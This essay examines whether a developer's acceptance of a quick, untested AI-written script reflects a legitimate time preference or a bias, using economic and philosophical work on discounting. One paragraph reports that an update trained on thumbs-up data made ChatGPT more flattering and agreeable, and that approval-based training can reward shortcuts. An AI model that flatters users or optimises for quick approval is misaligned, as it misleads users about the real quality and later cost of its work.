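# When a user's discounting of future costs is a legitimate preference and when it is a bias

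## How different reasons for ignoring a later cost produce the same choice

Economists use the term "intertemporal choice" for a decision that trades something now against something later, such as whether to save for retirement. Accepting work from an AI assistant can also be one. Suppose a developer has to merge two customer lists by the end of the afternoon and asks a coding assistant for a script. The assistant writes one in a minute, it works, and the developer clicks "accept". The script has no tests and doesn't explain why it drops certain rows, so whoever has to change it next year will spend a good while working out what it does. The script is a shortcut, an option that saves effort now but adds more later. Programmers call such shortcuts technical debt because they make later changes slower, riskier or more expensive, much as a loan adds interest.

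We can't tell from this story whether the developer made a mistake. The later drawback might be worth accepting, or the developer might never have thought of it.

Costs of this sort do occur in practice. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes to a project's code) that AI assistants had written in public projects, running automatic code checkers on the files before and after each change. Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem that the checkers could find. Nearly nine in ten of the problems were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, and 22.7% of the problems tracked were still in the project's latest version. In one case, GitHub Copilot put an undefined constant into an Intel library, which caused a runtime error that a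 maintainer fixed more than three weeks later. These figures give a sense of how often accepting code quickly leaves a problem behind, but because the checkers count problems rather than hours of work, they give little indication of how much work those problems cause.

### Time discounting and time preference

Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, distinguish time discounting from time preference, which people usually conflate when they talk about impatience. Time discounting means giving a later outcome less weight than a present one for any reason, such as the chance that it will never happen or that the person's tastes will have changed. Time preference means giving it less weight only because it is later. Someone who would rather have $100 today than $100 in a year because the payer might go bankrupt is discounting, but may have no time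 preference.

Impatience and a preference for certainty are hard to tell apart even in a laboratory. In an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, which Frederick and colleagues describe, 82% of one group chose 100 florins immediately over 110 florins in a month. When another group chose between a 50% chance of each, only 39% chose the earlier money. Much of the first group's apparent impatience was probably a preference for certainty. In another study, participants seemed to discount money at between 9% and 60% a year. Frederick and colleagues remark that no pure time preference might remain after allowing for inflation, doubts about payment and similar factors.

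The standard formula, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, combines all these reasons into one number, δ. It multiplies the value of an outcome by δ for each period of delay, so an outcome k periods away counts for δ^k of what it would count for now. If δ is 0.95 a year, 20 hours of work next year weigh as much as 19 hours today, and 20 hours ten years off weigh as much as about 12. Economists call this exponential discounting. Because the rate is constant, the passage of time alone gives no one a reason to abandon a plan. A developer who decides in January to do a job carefully in June will, other things equal, still want to when June comes. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way.

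People often discount inconsistently over time. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. The β, δ model accounts for this by adding one number, β, to exponential discounting. The present has a weight of 1, the next period βδ, the one after that βδ², and so on. When β equals 1, this is exponential discounting. When β is below 1, all later periods get the same extra discount relative to the present. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, an hour next year counts half as much as an hour today, but as much as an hour in two years. The extra weight on the present is called present bias, and it leads people to reverse choices they made in advance. A sophisticated person foresees the reversal and may try to prevent it, while a naive person expects to be careful next time.

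Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, report that estimates typically put β well below 1 and δ close to 1. They describe the general pattern of choosing more impatiently for the present than for the future as "present-focused" rather than as a "bias", because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake. Several quite different mechanisms lead to that pattern, and some of them involve no failure of self-control.

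### Five users who accept the same script

Some numbers make the difficulty easier to see. Accepting the script saves S = 5 hours today, compared with doing the job properly. If the code is still in use in a year, it will then cost C = 20 hours, and the probability of that is p. Treating the year as a single period, the user accepts if

S > β · δ · p · C

The right-hand side is the later cost as the user weighs it today. Since 5 is a quarter of 20, the user accepts whenever β · δ · p is less than 0.25, and many combinations of β, δ and p meet that condition.

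User A plans to delete the script as soon as it has merged the lists, and there is only a one in ten chance that it will remain after that. User B has a deadline this week and values an hour today as much as four hours later, though the code will almost certainly stay. User C knows that the code may well stay and cares about next year, but the effort of doing the job properly feels large right now. User D has not noticed that there is a later cost. User E runs a maintained system, estimates a one in five chance that the code will still be there in a year, and knowingly accepts that risk.

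| User | Reason for accepting | β | δ | p | Later cost as the user weighs it | Expected later cost (p · C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Will delete the script | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| B | Faces a deadline | 1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 4.5 hours | 18 hours |
| C | Is present-biased | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| D | Has not noticed the later cost | 1 | 1 | 0.9 (true value) | 0 hours | 18 hours |
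| E | Knowingly takes a chance | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 hours | 4 hours |

All five click "accept".

A and E are perfectly patient, and on their own estimates they come out ahead in plain hours. They discount the later cost only by p. Ericson and Laibson point out that, with rewards, even a perfectly patient person should give less weight to a promised payment that may vanish before it arrives, and that the resulting choices can look like a preference for the present. E's case is risk acceptance, because E knowingly risks a later cost for a present gain.

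E's estimate of 0.2 may be too low. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines of code that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects, mostly for about seven months. With each contribution counted equally, later commits changed or deleted 24% of the lines from assistants that work on tasks a developer starts and reviews, 35% of the lines from humans, and 38% of the lines from Devin, a more autonomous agent. So most code in established projects stays unchanged for at least that long. Some unchanged lines may also be unused, so survival is not quite the same as p. Even so, 0.9 is easier to defend than 0.2 for a maintained system, and E should have a specific reason for the lower estimate.

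B's choice looks the oddest, since B gives up an expected 18 hours later to save 5 now. A δ of 0.25 is equivalent to an interest rate of 300% a year. But B need not care less about next year in itself to choose this way, because an hour before the deadline is more useful to B than an hour after it. Frederick and colleagues list a related effect among those that inflate measured discount rates. An extra $100 may be less useful to someone in five years because that person expects to be richer by then. Strictly speaking, the deadline belongs in the value of the hour rather than in the discount factor, but putting it in δ keeps the inequality short and doesn't change B's choice.

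C accepts the script only because of present bias (β). Without it, the later cost would weigh 8 hours, more than the 5 saved, so C would turn the script down. C would also have turned it down if asked a week earlier, because β would then have halved both the saving and the cost, to 2.5 and 4 hours. C's choice looks like an error because it conflicts with C's own plan, but it takes a further argument to show that the plan should count for more than the choice.

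D's case is inattention. D chose without noticing the later cost or thinking about it, so the choice does not mean that D gives next year a low weight. This may be common. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers trusted AI-generated code too much and accepted it without proper checking. Economists have seen similar choices when people buy appliances. People who buy cheap, inefficient models behave as if they discounted future energy savings at very high rates, 102% a year for gas water heaters and 243% for electric ones in one set of estimates that Frederick and colleagues report. Some of those buyers may be very impatient. Others may not have known about the savings, not believed in them, or not known how to use the information they had to choose well. The efficient models may also have had drawbacks that the researchers did not count.

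On a first look, A, B and E are acting on preferences, and C and D are making errors. But the hours involved don't distinguish the two groups. B and D both face an expected cost of 18 hours and lose 13 hours on balance, yet only B's choice looks legitimate. Similarly, C and E both give the later cost a weight of 4 hours, but only E seems to be acting on a preference.

The problem gets harder when two reasons apply to the same user. Suppose D hasn't noticed the later cost but also has the same deadline as B. If told about the 20 hours, D would discount them to 4.5 and still accept. D's choice was uninformed, but D would have made the same choice knowing the cost.

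### What one click leaves open

Someone who sees only the acceptance can infer that β · δ · p, with p as the user imagined it, was below 0.25. They can't tell which of the three factors made the product so low, or how far below 0.25 it was. Frederick and colleagues note the same limit in experiments: a person who takes 100 units of something today over 120 in a year has revealed only that their discount rate is at least 20%. Even this holds only if the person was weighing the two options.

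Richer answers give only limited help in separating these reasons. In *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019) asked 33 developers at two Greek companies to imagine a free week in a project. They could build a feature that was due later anyway, or spend the five days integrating a software library that added no new features but had a 60% chance of saving work over the life of the project. The developers gave the smallest saving that would make them choose the library, for projects lasting from one year to ten. The researchers stated the 60% to try to hold p constant. The answers ranged from 1 day to 80 (anything under 8.3 days is an expected loss), and most developers wanted a bigger saving when the project was longer. Between one-year and two-year projects, the change in the median answer implied a continuously compounded discount rate of about 70%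 a year, or a δ of roughly one half.

That establishes discounting in the broad sense, but not time preference. Becker and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the rates came from time preference, a distorted sense of how long a year is, or people discounting gains and losses differently. Some respondents explained that they had multiplied by 0.6. Others wanted to know how big the team was or how much of the project remained, which are sensible questions that have nothing to do with impatience.

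Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, repeated the exercise with 129 professionals and students and again found discounting, with answers ranging from 1 to 700 days. People who had been responsible for more areas of software work discounted less, but the researchers could detect no effect from years of experience. They speculate that people with broader experience find distant outcomes easier to picture. If that is right, part of the discounting in these surveys is closer to D's problem than to B's, but the study was observational, so it cannot establish this. All these developers gave an exact figure for their indifference, and some also gave reasons, whereas a click provides neither.

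The same ambiguity arises when companies train assistants on approval, meaning the favourable judgements of users or paid raters. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and the company fits a reward model to predict which they will pick. The reward model scores each answer, and a larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. The company then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that nobody observes the reward directly, so the method has to infer it from people's choices. If users keep picking quick scripts over careful ones, quick scripts will score higher, whether those users resemble A or D. Approval can also come from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes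 how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into reward signals and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The feedback mostly arrives within an hour of an edit, while the 20 hours in the example come a year later. One reported measure is whether edits persist in the codebase, but a shortcut that sits there untouched until it causes trouble would do well on that measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a different problem with approval. An update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a signal, among other changes, made ChatGPT noticeably more inclined to flatter and agree, and the users who tried it before release had seemed to like it.

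To tell the five users apart, we need facts that the click doesn't show and a standard for which kinds of discounting are mistakes. Given that standard, it makes sense to check first whether the user knew about the later cost and understood it, because β and δ describe how a person weighs a cost, and D never weighed it. If the user did know, the next check is for present bias, the conflict between C's plan and C's choice. Then come risk and time horizon, meaning whether E has grounds for the one-in-five estimate and whether B's deadline justifies so steep a discount. Throwaway intent comes last. It is easy to claim, and A's low p holds only if A does delete the script.

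## Setting the standard: when discounting counts as a mistake

User B gives up an expected 18 hours next year to save 5 hours before a deadline. User C gives up an expected 8 hours to save 5, because the careful job feels like a lot of work right now. Most people would accept B's choice but doubt C's, although B loses far more hours. A rule that justifies both judgments is hard to find, because economists and philosophers disagree about whether discounting is ever a mistake in itself.

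Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, uses a choice between cookies to distinguish the main positions. An experimenter offers you one cookie now or two tomorrow, and you take the one, mainly because it comes sooner. She then offers you one cookie in seven days or two in eight, and you choose the two. A time neutralist thinks your first choice was a mistake, because nearness is no reason to prefer anything. A mainstream economist objects only to the combination of choices, because in a week you will want to switch to the single cookie. A permissivist thinks neither the individual choices nor the combination is a mistake.

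C chooses like the cookie eater. The neutralist and the economist disagree about a sixth user, F, who has always cared half as much about anything a year away as about the present. F has no present bias (β = 1, δ = 0.5) and, like C, thinks there is a 40% chance that the code will survive. F therefore counts the expected 8 hours as 4 and accepts the script, and would have made the same choice a week earlier.

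### Whether next year should count as much as today

Temporal neutrality is the view that any pure time preference is irrational. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that next year's feelings should be "just as important to me as my feelings next minute", as long as he could be equally sure of them. John Rawls agreed that timing makes no difference in itself. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender finds similar views among early economists. Arthur Pigou attributed time preference to a "faulty telescopic faculty", and Frank Ramsey to a "weakness of imagination". The economist Bryan Caplan defends neutrality in his *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, a 2020 series of posts on a book by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman. Caplan would still discount for uncertainty and the shortness of life, but thinks it is irrational to prefer a pleasure solely because it comes now.

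Someone who gives extra weight to costs and benefits just because they are near expects to end up with a worse life by their own judgment, and their only justification is that the good part comes first. F expects to lose 8 hours later to save 5 this week, and can't give any reason why this week's hours are more useful.

B's discount can be consistent with neutralism, because neutralists object to discounting welfare but most of them accept discounting goods. Greene quotes the philosopher John Broome, who thinks there are sound reasons to discount most things that people buy and sell, and perhaps none to discount well-being. An hour of a developer's time is closer to a good. B saves 5 hours before the deadline and expects to lose 18 later, so B breaks even if an hour before the deadline is worth 3.6 ordinary hours. If it is worth four, the hours saved are worth 20 and B gains by accepting.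 If it is worth only three, they are worth 15, and whatever tips B into accepting must be nearness. A neutralist therefore has to know how much of B's discount the deadline explains.

Callender doubts that anyone can do this calculation. Callender argues that real people never have a pure preference about time, because the passage of time always involves something else, such as ageing, changing tastes or the prospect of death. Greene replies that nearness can be a bad reason for a preference even when it isn't the only reason. Suppose you choose a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it is more likely to give you food poisoning. The low price doesn't make the food poisoning a good reason. This seems right, and it suggests examining a case like B's by removing the deadline and seeing whether the choice changes. But Greene's reply doesn't resolve the practical difficulty that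 Callender raises.

Rizzo and Whitman, in *Present Bias and Time Preference*, object on more philosophical grounds that your distant future self may have different values and may only partly be the same person as you, so caring less about that person may be no more irrational than caring less about a stranger. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this roughly the best case for discounting, since there is "less of you around" later on, but argues that the usual version justifies only a form of discounting that others could exploit. The argument gives little support to F, because few developers are only half the same person a year later, when the maintenance comes due.

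Some neutralists instead argue that favouring the near future makes lives go worse. The evidence is mixed. *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* reviews research in which steep discounting predicts smoking, poor saving and other bad outcomes. But its own study compared people's time biases with several measures of happiness and well-being, and found no sign that those who favoured the near future were worse off. However, the study's scenarios offered equal payoffs at different dates, so many of the people it counted as near-biased may use nearness only to break ties, which is harmless and isn't what F does.

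### Whether a change of mind is an error

Mainstream economists accept any steady discount rate as a legitimate preference. Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz asked in 1970 why anyone should disregard people's preferences about time while respecting their preferences about everything else. On this view, only C is making a mistake. F is merely impatient, and B would have made the same trade if asked a month before the deadline.

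The case against C rests on a result Robert Strotz published in 1955, that only steady discounting guarantees people will still want to carry out their plans when the time comes. Anyone else may undo their own plans and be worse off for it. A week before the merge, C thinks the careful job is better by 3 hours (8 against 5). Even at half weight, that advantage is worth 1.5 hours, so C spends an hour setting up a check that blocks untested code from the project. On the day, the script looks better by 1 hour (5 against 4), so C spends half an hour disabling the check. C ends up with the script anyway and has wasted an hour and a half. F never does this. As Greene puts it, a steady discounter who dislikes early exercise never sets the alarm, while someone like C sets it and then ignores it.

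Callender thinks this proves much less than economists suppose. To exploit C systematically, someone would have to know when C will change their mind and at what price, and such people are rare. The usual experiments ask people on a single day about rewards at different dates, and someone who gives a patient answer for next year and an impatient one for today has not yet reversed a choice. To observe a reversal, researchers have to ask again later. Wendy Janssens and colleagues did this in rural Nigeria, in a study Callender cites, and found that 43.4% of participants changed their choice over time. Only about half of those had shown the pattern that is supposed to reveal such reversals when asked at a single sitting. The others tended to be short of money after an unexpected fall in income, which is a good reason to change a plan.

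Callender also questions why an earlier preference should bind anyone. If someone bought a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago, we would find them strange rather than rational. Greene, a neutralist, agrees on this point. If different people may discount at different rates, it is hard to see why one person must keep the same rate for life. Greene concludes that the economists' position is an unstable compromise, and that we must either forbid time preference altogether or permit even the inconsistent kind.

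Caplan, also a neutralist, does count the inconsistency against people like C. In Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 2*, Caplan argues that time inconsistency means people *predictably* change their minds, and that if this is not a strong sign of irrationality, it's hard to know what would be. Rizzo and Whitman, who take the permissive side, reply that people have conflicting desires, to indulge and to hold back, and are still negotiating between them. A broken plan may be part of that negotiation, or the person may have learned that the plan requires giving up more than they thought. But they allow that someone who repeatedly makes the same plan and always breaks it may be failing to learn.

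The disagreement is fairly narrow, because much depends on what C learned in the meantime. If C had found out that the careful job would take 9 extra hours instead of 5, C would be right to drop it, since 9 is more than the expected 8. C would then be responding to new information, which has nothing to do with β. But in the example, C already knew a week ago that the job would take 5 extra hours, and the only change is that those hours now fall today.

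The economist Robert Sugden abandons the search for a consistent set of preferences behind people's choices, and would judge their situation by the opportunities open to them. He therefore wouldn't need to decide whether C's reversal or F's impatience is a mistake.

### Three ways to judge the choice

Economists need to judge whether policies make people better off before this argument is settled, so they have developed criteria they can use in the meantime.

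The simplest is the long-run criterion, which sets β to 1 and leaves δ alone. Ericson and Laibson call it a common choice and give the usual reason, that long-run preferences are the ones that persist. By this measure the script is a mistake for C and loses C 3 hours. The verdicts on B and F don't change, because neither has present bias to remove. An advantage of this criterion is that it measures how large a mistake is as well as identifying it.

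Whether the long-run criterion is fair to C depends on what β stands for. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, thinks the criterion would be right if present bias were a failure of control, as when a smoker lights a cigarette without consciously deciding to. But if the afternoon's effort really is more unpleasant than it seemed in advance, setting β to 1 ignores something that matters to C. Rasmusen distinguishes this criterion from a similar one that defines the best outcome as whatever the earliest self would commit all later selves to. Under that definition, someone would be right to commit to climbing Everest without oxygen next year in order to boast about it at a party tonight. The long-run criterion handles this case better because it also removes the extra weight on tonight's boasting.

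Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, prefer not to decide which choice is right when a person's choices conflict. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They compare choices across any circumstances that might sway the person without changing what the person gets, including how the options are worded and when the decision is made. B takes the script whatever the date, so the script is better for B. C takes it on the day but refuses it a week earlier, so neither option is better for C. Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps in exchange for a rule that never overrules a choice. The gaps can be large. They say that if the model's periods are days and β is noticeably below 1, the rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving. The rule probably has the same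 problem with a maintenance cost that is a year away.

Bernheim and Rangel do define a mistake, and their definition applies to the case of D, the user who never noticed the later cost. They would set aside choices that people make while misperceiving their options, and would call such a choice a mistake if the person chooses differently when they see the options correctly. For example, American visitors to London sometimes step in front of traffic because they look only to the left, and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. D made a mistake if D would refuse the script after hearing about the 20 hours. But if D also has B's deadline and would accept the script anyway, D was only uninformed.

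Bernheim and Rangel get close to the long-run criterion if we add the assumption that only decisions a person settles in one go count, and not those made step by step. For ordinary saving problems, the best plan is then the one the person would commit to at the first moment. If that moment is short, the answer is nearly the same as with β = 1. We judge the plan from the first moment because nothing has happened yet, whereas nobody knows how much the later selves would care about what has already happened.

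A third approach is to judge a choice by what the person would endorse under better conditions. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, whom Caplan's posts quote, look to the choices people would make with "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of willpower". The information condition handles D much as Bernheim and Rangel do. The willpower condition assumes an answer about C, because it treats the wish to avoid this afternoon's work as a weakness from the start. Asking which of their conflicting desires C would rather have doesn't settle the question either. Callender, drawing on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, asks why these higher-order preferences should always win. Someone may aspire to like coffee ice cream because it seems sophisticated, and then learn from enjoying chocolate that the aspiration was silly.

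### The later self is a party to the dispute

All these criteria rely mostly on the judgment of the person choosing, or of the same person at an earlier date. But the user a year later lives with the consequences, and may well wish they had chosen differently. That regret doesn't by itself prove the choice was a mistake.

Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, show why later regret can't be the test of a mistake. People discount the past as well as the future. Most of us would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than have to do it this evening. But for someone who discounts at a steady rate never to regret a choice, the past would have to count for more than the present, and increasingly so the further back it was. With a δ of 0.95 a year, a thirty-year-old would have to care about four times as much about an apple eaten at the age of three as about an apple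 today, which hardly anyone does. So even people who carry out their plans perfectly will tend to regret choices that put the benefit first and the cost later.

B is a good example. Suppose the code survives and B spends the 20 hours on it. The hours saved before the deadline were worth 20 ordinary hours at the time, but if B now gives that past benefit only half its weight, it is worth 10, and B wishes the script had never gone in. E took a one-in-five risk, and if the code survives, E spends 20 hours after saving only 5 and would regret that even with the past at full weight. The bet was still a good one on E's estimate, because the expected later work was only 4 hours. A standard that relied on regret would count B and E as mistaken along with C, and training an assistant on users' later verdicts would have the same problem.

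Rizzo and Whitman make a similar point in a passage that Caplan quotes with approval. People with a hangover feel the cost after the pleasure is over, so their regret shows only that the *remaining* costs outweigh the remaining benefits. People can also regret restraint, since those near death often wish they had lived more spontaneously.

Caplin and Leahy would agree that the later self is partial, but they think the present self is too. They call judging only by the preferences of the moment of choice the "dictatorship of the present", and they see no more reason to accept it than any other dictatorship. They would give some weight to the person's claims at each date. Even a small weight can make a difference. If F's present self gets full weight and next year's self, who no longer cares about the saving, gets a weight of *a*, the saving still counts as 5 hours, but the cost now counts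 as (0.5 + *a*) × 8. The script becomes the worse option once *a* is more than one eighth. For someone with the more ordinary δ of 0.95, giving each later year's self a weight of one twentieth would be enough to remove time discounting entirely. This reasoning doesn't determine the right weight, and Caplin and Leahy leave that open.

Another approach is to look for a neutral time from which to judge. Someone who decides a week ahead has not yet felt the benefit or the cost, so present bias doesn't distort the comparison. C's plan therefore looks more trustworthy than C's choice, but Bernheim and Rangel explain why it isn't automatically the better guide. Some would say that deciding in advance protects the plan from temptation, and others that people can appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Asking C which of the two should count doesn't help, because C has to answer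 at some particular time, and an answer given in advance is just another choice made ahead of time. The planning self isn't always wiser, either. Rizzo and Whitman mention anorexia, in which it dominates a self that might wish to eat.

The vantage point also doesn't remove F's discounting. However early F decides, the saving still comes a year before the cost, and F still halves the cost. To remove that discount, we would have to imagine people who don't know where in their lives they stand, as Rawls did. They would give no weight to mere position in time, so we would arrive at neutrality again.

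Rasmusen suggests judging between the selves as economists judge between people, by asking whether the winner could compensate the loser. If a later self would pay $20,000 to prevent a vice that is worth only $5,000 to the earlier one, preventing it passes this test, even if no money changes hands. It would fail a stricter test under which no self may end up worse off. Rasmusen finds that if people can save and borrow freely, the compensation test gives no reason to interfere with steady discounters, though it may with people like C. F's case suggests why. If F could pay someone for 5 hours of help today on credit and work off roughly 5 hours' worth of debt next year, F would prefer that to the script, even with F's impatience. So F's choice makes sense only if F has no way to get the time now that takes less work later, and it's worth finding out whether F has looked for one.

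### A working standard

No vantage point is neutral about everything, but most of these positions can accept a fairly modest standard. Accepting a shortcut is a mistake in either of two cases:

- The user would turn it down if they knew and understood the later cost and how likely it is.
- The user does know this, regularly decides against the same trade while both the saving and the cost lie ahead, and accepts it only when the saving is immediate, although nothing else relevant has changed.

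Neither a steep discount nor later regret is enough.

By this standard, A, B and E are acting on preferences, provided that their estimates would hold up given better information. D made a mistake unless D would have accepted the script anyway. C made a mistake if the conflict keeps happening. If it has happened only once, it is a reason to look more closely, because C may have learned something about the job or about what they want.

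Neutralists would object that the standard doesn't count F's choice as a mistake. Caplan and Greene would call the choice irrational however steadily F makes it. The standard does give F the benefit of the doubt, and one practical reason to do so is that an observer who can't see F's other commitments will struggle to tell F from someone with a deadline. Caplin and Leahy would object that the standard gives next year's self no say. Bernheim and Rangel could accept the first test but would want a further argument for favoring C's plan in the second. Rizzo and Whitman could perhaps accept the second test because it requires a repeated pattern, but Callender would still ask what is wrong with the pattern, and Sugden would reject the whole attempt to set a standard.

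The standard determines only whether a choice is a mistake, not whether anyone should step in. Even Caplin and Leahy think it is often best to let people make their own mistakes.

### Costs that fall on other people

So far, the same person has saved 5 hours today and lost 20 next year, but in software the loss often falls on someone else. The developer may have moved to another team, and a colleague may have to work out why the script drops certain rows.

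In that case β and δ are irrelevant, because they describe how a user weighs their own future. A user's preference, however steady or well informed, doesn't make it legitimate to spend a colleague's time. Even if we treat later selves as separate people, the colleague has a stronger complaint than next year's B. Next year's B may still benefit from having met the deadline, and B is the person best placed to speak for both present and future selves, while the colleague may have gained nothing and had no say.

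Such a cost can be acceptable if the colleague agrees to it, or if the team has decided that meeting this deadline is worth some cleanup later. The employer may also have the authority to make that trade, since it pays for everyone's hours. These conditions depend on other people, so B's impatience is not evidence that any of them holds.

In many cases, the later work falls partly on the user and partly on other people. Suppose B would do 4 of the 20 hours and colleagues would do the other 16. If the code has a 90% chance of surviving, B can legitimately discount only B's own expected 3.6 hours. The other 14.4 expected hours fall on the colleagues, who might not share the deadline.

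## Checking whether the user knew and understood the later cost

Whether the user knew about the later cost is the easiest thing to check, because telling them often takes only a sentence or two. The result is also the hardest to dispute. Caplan and Callender disagree about whether F can legitimately care less about next year, but neither has much reason to defend D, who never considered next year.

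People fail to take a cost into account for different reasons. The cost may have been invisible to them. Suppose a shop owner who can't program asks for a booking site, and the site lets any visitor read other customers' details. The owner couldn't see this from the screen and needs to be told what could happen. Or the cost may have been visible but unnoticed. D, a developer, would have seen that the script had no tests by looking for them, so pointing out that they are missing is enough. Or the person may have noticed the cost but found it too hard to evaluate. Many developers know that untested code causes trouble but can't say whether avoiding a likely 20 hours of work next year is worth 5 hours today. They need help comparing the two.

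### The disclosure test

The simplest check is to tell the user how much work the choice will create later and see whether the choice changes. An assistant could tell D that the script has no tests, doesn't explain why it drops rows, and will probably still be in use next year, when changing it would take about 20 hours. It could add that a careful version would take 5 more hours now. The original choice was a mistake if D now turns the script down, but not if D accepts it again because of a deadline like B's.

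The accuracy of the assistant's estimate matters more with the deadline than without it. Without the deadline, D should refuse the script if the later work would take more than about 5.6 hours, so the assistant's estimate could be well above or below 20 hours without changing the answer. With the deadline, the threshold is about 22 hours, so an assistant that said 25 hours instead of 20 would talk D out of an acceptable choice and make it look like an error.

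Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, ran this kind of test on light bulbs. A package of four incandescent bulbs cost about $4, the same as one compact fluorescent bulb, which would save about $40 in electricity and replacements over eight years. They gave 1,533 members of a nationally representative online panel $10 each to spend on bulbs. Most participants chose between the two packages at 15 different pairs of prices, read two screens of information, and then chose again. One group read about running costs, while a control group read about bulb sales and how many bulbs American buildings contain. The experimenters carried out one of each person's choices, so the choices had real consequences.

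At equal prices, 77% of the informed group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. On average, the information raised what people would pay for it relative to the incandescents by $2.30. So ignorance or inattention explained some of the original choices. But nearly a quarter of the informed group still preferred incandescents, and some would have paid much more to get them.

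A second experiment, in four home improvement stores, found no detectable effect. Research assistants used an iPad to show half of the shoppers the running costs of the bulbs they planned to buy. The fluorescent share rose by 0.4 percentage points, and the data make an increase of more than about 6 points unlikely. An extra 20% discount raised the share by about 10 points, so the shoppers hadn't all made up their minds before they arrived. Allcott and Taubinsky suggest that people may already have learned about the costs from displays in the aisle, or that shoppers found the information harder to use among hundreds of packages.

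Experimenters have also tested whether disclosure makes people less impatient for money. In one laboratory experiment, they offered people a choice between earlier and later payments, and told some of them the annual interest rate they would earn by waiting and the current market rates. People without this information chose as if they discounted at 20% to 25% a year, and people with all of it at 15% to 17.5%. Some of that drop probably came from better arithmetic. But people who saw the market rates also learned what they could earn or borrow at elsewhere, which is a good reason to change an answer even for someone who had fully understood the original offer.

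### What the user's second answer proves

If a user takes in the information and their choice doesn't change, that is good evidence that ignorance wasn't the reason for it. That condition can be hard to meet. Allcott and Taubinsky ended their explanation with a quiz question whose answer was on the same screen. Only 64% of people got it right the first time, and 89% had typed the correct number after a second attempt and then a message giving the answer. But in a survey at the end of the study, only about 30% gave a figure for the savings that matched what they had read. The information had raised these people's valuations by about a third more than it did on average.

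Someone who did take in the information may keep the incandescent bulb for good reasons. They may dislike waiting for a fluorescent to warm up, or expect to break the bulb long before the eight years are over. The second reason is like user A's plan to delete the script, and is acceptable if the expectation is realistic. Others may have a bias that information doesn't correct, such as giving too little weight to savings that arrive in small amounts over many years. Information might not correct present bias either, since C knew about the 20 hours from the start and would pass the disclosure test.

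Users may also make the same choice after learning about a later cost, even though they now give that cost much more weight. When D has a deadline, the information raises the weight D gives the later work from nothing to 4.5 hours, and D still clicks "accept". Similarly, in the light bulb data, information affected sales just below the usual price about as much as a 94-cent price cut would have, although it raised the valuations of the people close to switching by $2.11. So asking how much time the user would spend now to avoid the later work is more informative than asking only whether they still want the script.

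If the choice does change, the user may have learned something, or may just be doing what they think the assistant wants. To check for this, Allcott and Taubinsky also told some participants about the fluorescent bulb's drawbacks, including its mercury, and found much the same effect. An assistant can do something similar by mentioning the 5 extra hours along with the 20. But treating the whole change as a corrected mistake is justified only if the information did nothing except remove ignorance and inattention. Allcott and Taubinsky call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach.

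### When the sums are too hard

A user who knows the hours, the probability and the date still has to combine them, and people are bad at this. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) tested whether this difficulty could explain hyperbolic discounting, the common pattern in which people seem very impatient over short delays and much less impatient per year over long ones.

Researchers asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, by choosing between each payment and a range of smaller sums today. The same people also valued "atemporal mirrors" of those payments. The mirror of $50 in 12 months is $50 reduced by 4% twelve times and paid without delay, so it is worth 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60. Working this out takes the same kind of repeated discounting as valuing a delayed payment. But patience and temptation can't affect the answer because there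 is no wait, so anyone who values the mirror at $20 or $40 has made a mistake.

People systematically valued payments too low after a few rounds of shrinking and too high after many, as they would under hyperbolic discounting if each round were a month. With real delays, the annual impatience implied by people's choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 rounds, so the decline was 86% as strong with no delay. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β, δ model to the mirror data, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also got a β of 0.85, which economists would usually take as strong evidence of present bias. People who gave low values in the mirrors also tended to give low values to delayed payments (correlation 0.34), which suggests that the same errors affect both.

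People also seem to have some idea of when they are getting it wrong. The researchers asked another 645 people, after each set of choices, how certain they were that they valued the payment in the range their choices implied. Between delays of about one month and seven years, implied annual impatience fell by a factor of 4.5 when people had any doubt, but only by a factor of 2 when they had none. Answers given without doubt or inconsistency showed only a tenth as much decline as the rest. From this comparison, Enke and colleagues attribute at least 90% of the decline to errors in valuation. Doubtful people may differ in other ways, so the comparison alone wouldn't prove this, but the researchers also made the problem harder on purpose. They wrote payments or dates as algebra, so that one year became "(6*2/3-3) years" plus some months and days that came to zero, and gave people 25 seconds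 to answer. This increased doubt and strengthened the hyperbolic pattern.

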